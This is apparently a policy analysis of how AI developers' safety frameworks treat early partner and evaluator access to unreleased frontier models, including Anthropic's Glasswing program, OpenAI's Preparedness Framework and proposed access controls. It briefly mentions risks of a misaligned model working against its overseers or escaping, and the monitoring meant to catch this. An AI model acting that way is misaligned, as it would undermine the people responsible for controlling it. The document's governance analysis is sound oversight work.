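Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all "publicly deployed" models, but it covers an "internally deployed" model only if the model could pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. For internal models, the only risks that count are that the model works against the people in charge of it or that it automates research. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis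 when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks of those two kinds.

A model that 200 chosen organisations can use is neither public in the ordinary sense nor purely internal. If "publicly deployed" includes deployment to any outside customer, Anthropic's policy covers such a model in full. If the term means generally available, Anthropic has to report on the model only because its own staff also use it, and the risk of a partner misusing it wouldn't trigger a report.

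Anthropic leaves such questions to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Under the policy, the officer also reviews major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships", so Anthropic apparently considers some partner programs to be deployment. But these reviews are internal, and outsiders can't read the results.

Anthropic's policy was clearer in its October 2024 version. Models for general access had to pass intensive red-teaming before Anthropic could treat their safeguards as adequate, while internal use, safety testing and deployment to "sufficiently trusted users" required access controls and monitoring instead. All of these came under the same deployment standard, so giving a model to a red-teamer was in effect deployment under lighter rules. In a non-binding plan from the same month, Anthropic (2026) said that when partners needed different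 safeguards, it would assess how trustworthy they were and how much good their work would do, and that this vetting would make up for the weaker safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 mentions the old arrangement only briefly. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include access controls for trusted users, who can be exempt from the model's safety classifiers. The policy doesn't limit how many people can have this exemption or include Anthropic's criteria for deciding whom to trust.

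The rewrite also made it less important whether partner access counts as deployment. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. In most circumstances, then, calling Glasswing a public deployment would mainly require Anthropic to publish an analysis, rather than keep partners out until the model met a fixed standard.

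### OpenAI's wider net

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its first example is every frontier model that OpenAI plans to "deploy externally". The framework sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention the public. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers in June therefore looks like a covered deployment, even though OpenAI called this a testing period.

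Red-teaming almost certainly doesn't count as deployment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI has to measure what a model can do before deploying it, partly through expert red-teaming and independent third-party evaluations. If sending a model to an evaluator were deployment, OpenAI would have to finish its assessment before starting an important part of that assessment.

The framework also gives evaluators a good reason to use a helpful-only model, because OpenAI wants to know how much a determined attacker could get out of the model.

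Under OpenAI's framework, limited release is both a deployment that needs safeguards and a safeguard itself. OpenAI calls the safeguard "trust-based access", and it involves showing that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. The company can support this claim with identity checks, existing customer relationships, and gradual release to wider groups. It could therefore argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because only a few vetted people will have it.

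That argument is often sound, but it depends on access staying with those people. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview included people nobody had vetted. If a program's logins might reach the wrong users, trust-based access would be a poor defence unless OpenAI combined it with monitoring or limits on the model itself.

The argument also gets weaker as a program grows. OpenAI reviews a model again if its deployment conditions change so much that an earlier report no longer applies. Expanding access from 20 vetted customers to the general public would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether OpenAI should review the model again when a program grows from 50 organisations to 200, all vetted in the same way.

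In ambiguous cases, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. It also recommends whether to deploy, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company promises to publish its results for "major deployments", another term it doesn't define. OpenAI could therefore put a small preview through the whole internal review without publishing the results.

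OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Its threshold for harm is close to the one in the state laws and much lower than that of the Preparedness Framework, which concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

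| | Anthropic, scaling policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines deployment? | No | No | No |
| Main models covered | Public ones, and the riskiest internal ones | Those OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and major internal agents | Those deployed externally, and some internal ones |
| Does a small customer preview trigger an assessment? | Unclear | Yes, if the model might reach a new level of danger | Probably, if the model is large enough for the laws to apply |
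| Does red-teaming trigger one? | Apparently not | No | Apparently not |
| Can chosen users get fewer safeguards? | Yes, if trusted | Yes, if trust or other measures make up for it | Safeguards depend on how OpenAI releases the model |

### When the public gets the model but not all its abilities

In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

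OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, but it planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work first for "a small group of alpha testers" and then for more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The model was public while some of its most dangerous abilities were still in testing. A rule based only on whether a *model* has been deployed would miss this second, narrower release. OpenAI's framework could count it as a significant change in the conditions of deployment.

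At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, so they apply regardless of who has access to the model. It also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted only some of its work. It paused certain training for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and that by the time it did, it had specified the safeguards.

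OpenAI is rewriting the framework because models are approaching thresholds that the company mostly wrote in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (18 August 2026). OpenAI still used the existing framework for Astra's release in September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. It has no separate stage for outside testers, although some of them work on models that are still in the research stage.

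### What other companies wrote in 2025

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before a model became generally available. Read literally, this wording would have let Google give a dangerous model to hundreds of partners without an approved safety case. In September 2025, the company described these reviews as coming before external launches, a term that could more easily include a partner program, and extended them to some large internal deployments.

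Meta's framework of February 2025 had a stricter written rule. If Meta judged a model high risk, it would not release it and would limit access to a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. A program like Glasswing would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, listed phased release and trusted users among its possible safeguards. In August 2025, xAI suggested it might reserve a future model's full abilities for trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

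These wordings are more than a year old, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has published five versions of its framework since February. But the wordings differ enough that the same preview could have needed a full review at one company and none at another.

### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, fall into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with reasons, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

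Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median company fell furthest short of the best existing practice in governance, where it scored 20% out of an achievable 75%.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, such as pausing development. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Leaving a term like "deployment" undefined has much the same effect, because the company can decide for each program whether its rules apply, and outsiders can't easily show that it decided wrongly.

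The study also notes that California requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal deployment. A framework that applies only from public launch therefore doesn't satisfy the law. But the requirement covers the developer's own use, so it does little to settle how a framework should treat partners.

The grades measure only whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, and the researchers accept that the scoring involved judgment. They graded Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so the 34% doesn't describe the current version. They also point out that low scores against the standards of nuclear power may be natural in such a young field.

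### The Bing trial in India

In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials mixing in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed the trials beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction confirms the main part of it.

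Neither company's current framework existed in 2022. Under OpenAI's present wording, a trial like this would be an external deployment if OpenAI ran it, because the people using Bing were ordinary users of a search engine, not people evaluating a model under contract. The small scale of the trial wouldn't exempt it.

But Microsoft ran the trial, and OpenAI's framework covers what OpenAI deploys. To cover the trial, OpenAI would have to count giving Microsoft the model as the deployment, and assess what Microsoft might do with it when it hands the model over. Otherwise a partner could extend access from its own engineers to the public without the developer making a new decision.

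A better definition of deployment probably wouldn't have prevented the trial, because the companies already had a board to review deployments and Microsoft went ahead without asking it. Technical limits on what a partner can connect to the model would have been more useful, as would a contract requiring OpenAI's consent for each new group of users. Anthropic's rule that its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews deployment partnerships at least applies at the right time, because the developer has the most influence before it signs.

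### Mythos Preview

Anthropic published more about Mythos Preview than its policy clearly required. On the day it announced Project Glasswing, it released a system card that covered the partners' access and the monitoring of their exchanges.

According to the card, Anthropic also held back an early version for a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which the company hadn't done before. So Anthropic treated wide internal use as a decision that needed separate checks, well before any outsider joined Glasswing.

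According to the card, the decision to withhold the model from the public didn't come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This fits the policy's text. Version 3.4 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to hold the model back.

Version 3.1 was in force in April, and Anthropic has since adjusted the rules on when a single model needs its own analysis, so the current wording is an imperfect guide to what the company had to do then. But Anthropic's list of changes between the two versions doesn't include removing a threshold for cyberattacks.

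OpenAI's framework would have handled the same model differently, because cybersecurity is one of the three dangers it tracks. OpenAI would need strong safeguards against misuse before deploying a model with these skills outside the company, including to partners. It could still have run a program like Glasswing without blocking members' requests, but its Safety Advisory Group would have had to consider whether vetting and monitoring were enough.

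Anthropic's decision to publish the card was good practice, but it sets a weak precedent. No clear rule in the company's policy required it, so Anthropic could do less next time. The American state laws may matter more here than the company's own framework.

### Do the frameworks count what testers take away?

Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrate on two ways people could cause harm with a model, by misusing it through a product or by stealing its weights. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic repeatedly asks developers to show that neither would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* protects "critical assets" and gives weights, training data and customer data as examples. A tester's notes on how to get the best out of an unreleased model aren't obviously any of these.

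Stelling and colleagues, who grade the frameworks, also separate measures that stop theft or a model's own escape from measures that prevent misuse. They add a third category for evidence that a model is safe when those measures aren't enough. A company could do well in all three categories without asking what outsiders had learned from its model.

Until October 2024, the lower security standard in Anthropic's policy included a commitment to protect against distillation attacks. Anthropic removed it because models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to warrant it, but noted that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. Models are now far more capable, yet version 3.4 of the policy mentions distillation only in its history of past changes.

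This omission is hard to defend. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, so distilling Mythos through a partner's account would be something like stealing a weaker copy of it. Anthropic watches for distillation in practice, so the gap is more in its policy than in its behaviour. But the policy is where Anthropic explains which risks should affect a decision to widen access.

Leaving out know-how is easier to justify, because these frameworks are about catastrophes, and a tip on how to divide up a large program before searching it for bugs is very unlikely to cause one. Tracking every useful trick would also soon make a framework unworkable. The companies protect some knowledge by other means. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, can't disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

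OpenAI does recognise that techniques improve, so it treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, watches for better methods, and reassesses its tests when needed. If a tester published a much better way to use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have a reason to test Astra again. But it wouldn't have to check whether the method also made a rival's model, or one that anyone can download, more dangerous.

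The spread of a model's abilities could loosen its developer's own rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These are serious conditions, but if the other developer had caught up partly by using outputs or methods from OpenAI's testers, the leak would have helped OpenAI qualify to weaken its safeguards.

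Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Know-how that spread from its testers could shorten that lead, and neither company's framework requires the company to find out how a rival caught up.

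## Should early access be narrowed, widened or better recorded?

Neither the laws nor the companies' own frameworks settle how many outsiders should use an unreleased model, so developers mostly decide for themselves. Some researchers want outsiders to have the same access as a developer's own staff. Others would admit fewer people, because anyone with a login might leak it. There is also a case for choosing testers by purpose and giving the strongest models first to people who defend computer systems. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different testers, and a team of six evaluators poses a different problem from a bank with hundreds of engineers.

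### The case for widening

*Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers should have access to the same models as a developer's employees. AI does a growing share of research, so researchers with older models get less done. The essay predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, a delay that puts outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. In one forecast it uses, the best model of February 2029 makes software research 84 times faster, while a model three months older makes it 9 times faster. The essay says these figures probably overstate the gap, since outsiders often work in fields where AI helps less.

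A commenter on the essay added that most safety researchers will be outsiders when their work matters most. Only one company can be in the lead, so even its rivals' safety staff will lack its best model.

Evaluators also need access to test well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that better access reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that a test misses. They propose three levels:

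- At AL1, evaluators send prompts, read the answers and get little information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update.
- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information about it. This suits a significant jump in ability.
- At AL3, they can examine all the internals, retrain the model and get comprehensive information. This suits a step change, or a release decision that depends on the results.

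The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators made similar complaints in July 2026, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Unnamed testers said they sometimes got days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one access point with a cap on use, so they couldn't finish large tests in time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a company had asked EquiStamp for a harder test of hacking skill, which would have meant buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

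Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing periods are short and the limits tight because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. That is a reason to give evaluators access earlier as well as for longer.

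These people would all benefit from more access, but their complaint about time is easy to believe because the documented evaluations have been so short. The security risk is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and could carry know-how from one AI company to another. They think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries would probably contain them, but few developers have tried these safeguards on AL3 access, so this is largely a reasonable guess.

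### The case for narrowing

Each added user raises the chance of a leak, as the earlier calculation showed, and a model ahead of anything public is worth more to a thief. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a similar argument when Anthropic kept European institutions out of Glasswing. He told Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers "while minimizing leak risk and bureaucratic drag". He said the British institute had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". At the time, the American government also opposed wider access on security grounds.

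The argument is stronger against large customer programs than against evaluators. If 1,000 employees can use a model and the developer admits 200 equally careful outside researchers, the expected number of leaks rises by a fifth. The commenter who expected most safety researchers to be outsiders said the added risk could be kept small at this ratio. Admitting 4,000 users through a security program instead would multiply the company's expected leaks by five.

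Narrowing early access also does little to protect a model's weights, because testers rarely hold them. A thief would have to break into the developer or a cloud company to get the weights, however few testers there are. Having fewer testers does leave fewer logins to steal or borrow, but that is a smaller benefit than protecting the weights would be.

The benefit of keeping early access narrow is also temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, keeping a hospital out of Glasswing protects nobody, and the hospital has lost months in which it could have fixed its systems. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools.

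### Differential access

Differential access, an idea from 2025, starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can use the same skills. A developer that asks only how criminals might misuse a model will keep it from defenders too. Under differential access, the developer also asks who could do the most good with the model and tries to give those people a lead. It has three approaches, which get stricter as models become more capable:

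- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk models. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps even for download, and encourages defenders to use it through subsidies or early access.
- **Manage Access** is for models of medium risk. The developer checks who its users are and gives trusted ones more. The maker of an operating system might get nearly everything, while a small security firm could write code to prove that a flaw is real but not plan an attack on a named target.
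- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state. Only a few closely monitored defenders get it.

To choose between them, the developer rates the model's skills in each area on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest score. It then considers how much other people depend on each defender and whether that defender can keep the model secure.

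The answers often conflict. A water company, for example, matters a great deal to its customers but may have weak security. The developer or a government could keep the model and run simulated attacks for other organisations. The water company would then get a list of its weaknesses without having a login that someone could steal.

Anthropic's security programs now look a lot like Manage Access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, and Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes them in detail. Defense Access is open to regional hospitals, local utilities and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and admits only organisations. Specialized Access, which Glasswing's members moved into, has the fewest blocks and covers systems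 such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the American government jointly review applicants for that tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. Safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain off limits in that tier. But for most of what a skilled attacker does, filters protect only the broadest tier, and above it Anthropic relies on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do.

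### Did the defenders use their head start?

Giving defenders a head start is only worthwhile if they fix what they find. On 22 May Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

In November, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gave a much bleaker account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers with no fix recorded.

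The figures 217 and 10,000 cover different flaws, so dividing one by the other does not show that defenders fixed about 2% of what they found. The ledger covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned with its own models. Partners mostly search their own software and repair it themselves, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws which companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch never appear in the ledger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) also counts the two groups of flaws separately.

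| | Partners' findings | Anthropic's open-source scans |
|---|---|---|
| Found | At least 129,000 verified flaws, April to July | 37,966 candidates by 2 November |
| Checked | By the partners | 6,376 by outside security firms, which confirmed 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | Mostly unnecessary | 5,087 |
| Fixed | Unknown | 217 by the ledger, 629 by Anthropic's dashboard |

The partners' total comes from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched. So the share of their flaws that partners fixed, which is the most important number for the defenders' case, isn't public.

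VulnCheck also made the open-source results look worse than they are. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, but only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger. In September, VulnCheck's own researcher, Garrity (2026), noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By that measure, maintainers fixed another 208 in about two months, whereas VulnCheck complained that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between September and November.

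VulnCheck was also alarmed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) instead explains that many of the reports duplicated Anthropic's other findings, and that Anthropic had now marked them as duplicates. This still reflects poorly on Anthropic, because it means that some maintainers had received the same flaw twice.

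VulnCheck is right about the burden on maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without being checked by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl has published, 19 described no vulnerability, 6 were of low severity and 9 were awaiting a decision. Claude's severity ratings are also inflated. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

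Another 4,458 reported flaws have no known patch. At the autumn's rate of about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix them all. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are wrong and some fixes go unnoticed, but clearing it would probably still take longer than the lead Anthropic expected to have.

The case for giving defenders early access therefore looks fairly strong for companies that can repair their own code and weak for volunteers who have to check a stranger's reports. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox bugs before announcing them, and in May Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had just issued more than five times its usual number of patches. But businesses also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic attributed largely to their fixing their own software. Some of Glasswing's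 benefit may come from having a capable security team and plenty of credits rather than from early access.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That count isn't enough to decide whether early access should change, because defenders may have patched the rest in time, or attackers may never have had a use for them.

### Who gets left out

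Early access is also commercially valuable. A bank that repairs its systems months before its competitors has lower risks and probably lower costs, and a security firm can build a product around a model that its rivals can't buy. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that Glasswing's places went to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be included. In May, leading American banks had the model but European banks did not. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former European Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power".

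Nobody seems to have measured how large this economic lead is. There is also a good reason for Glasswing to start with big companies, since a repair to a phone's operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But that only justifies choosing firms whose software other people depend on, and is less convincing for a bank, whose repairs mainly protect itself and its customers.

Anthropic has answered part of the objection. Smaller organisations can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. But the credits pay only for the model's work, and the scarce resource is the time people have to review its output.

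Small firms can also benefit if early testers share what they find. In May Anthropic changed its policy on what Glasswing partners may disclose, after critics argued that the restrictions disadvantaged smaller organisations. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

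Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may also soften their criticism, as METR has partly admitted doing. The comments under *Model access for third-parties* suggest how this can happen without any threat from the developer. One commenter thought METR had a good reason not to reveal special access, because other groups would then pester the AI companies for the same. Another was baffled that safety researchers were making the companies' arguments for them. The second commenter has the stronger argument, because a company can easily turn down requests, but readers can't judge an evaluator's report without knowing what access the evaluator had.

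### Six ways to manage the channel

Developers could make early access safer without changing how many people have it. The table compares six proposals by the route they affect: access to the model, its outputs, or knowledge about it.

| Measure | Route | Main cost | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts and logs | Access, outputs | Privacy and staff time | Partly, at Google and Anthropic |
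| Register of who has access | Access | Gives thieves a list of targets | Only in confidence, as with OpenAI's June customers |
| Outputs marked for each tester | Outputs | May spoil code, and rewriting removes the mark | No public example |
| Dated publication rights | Knowledge | Rivals learn too | Standard for software flaws, rare for evaluations |
| Notice to regulators | Mainly access | Leaks and political favouritism | Partly, but without lists of testers |
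| Legal category between testing and release | Access, outputs | Disputes over the boundary | Not in the state laws or the AI Act |

Named accounts would bring the most benefit for the effort involved. If each person has their own login, which expires when the work ends, a developer can see who is using the model and cut off one person without cutting off a whole company. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts and audit trails for evaluators, and the RUSI study made similar suggestions. Google's Fairwind rule and Anthropic's data retention already do part of this, though retention will protect less if many organisations take up the zero-retention option Anthropic has promised. Evaluators would also benefit if each account had its own usage limit, in place of the shared access points they complained about in July.

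A register of everyone with early access would show how far it has spread, but publishing the names would give spies a list of targets. A developer could instead publish the number of organisations and individual accounts, and give the names to a regulator. It could also publish a hash of the list each month, as Anthropic's vulnerability ledger does for each finding before revealing the details. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The developer could then show the list to investigators years later and prove that nobody had edited it. It would have to add random text to the list before computing the hash, so that outsiders couldn't confirm a guess at the list's contents by computing the hash themselves.

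**Marked outputs** would help trace leaks mostly where the developer has promised to keep no transcripts, because a developer that keeps logs can search them for a leaked passage. In principle, eight choices between two equally good phrasings can distinguish 256 testers, enough for the roughly 200 organisations that Glasswing had after its June expansion. But short pieces of code offer few such choices, and anyone who rewrites the text destroys the mark.

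**Dated publication rights** would fix when knowledge spreads, but wouldn't stop it from spreading. The software industry normally reveals a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears. An evaluator could have a similar right to publish its conclusions by a set date without the developer's approval, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm. Evaluators could then criticise developers more safely, and smaller firms would at least know when they would learn what larger ones already knew. The right suits conclusions better than methods, because a dated right to publish training secrets would give developers a strong reason to show evaluators less.

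**Notifying regulators** of early access would take little extra work, since large developers already send reports about their models to New York and the European Commission. Those reports could include the number of outside users, which safeguards the developer removed for them, and any use by people the developer hadn't approved. The notice should not turn into a request for permission, as it did with OpenAI's customers in June.

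A **separate legal category** would end the need to treat every program as either testing or release. It could apply once outsiders use the model for their own work, or once the number of accounts passes a fixed limit, and require developers to keep logs and promptly report unauthorised access, even if nobody has been hurt. But it could also weaken the law. A program like Glasswing probably already counts as deployment in California, so a category with lighter duties would let its developer publish less than it must now. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the existing deployment duties and adding new ones only for large or long tests that those duties don't cover.
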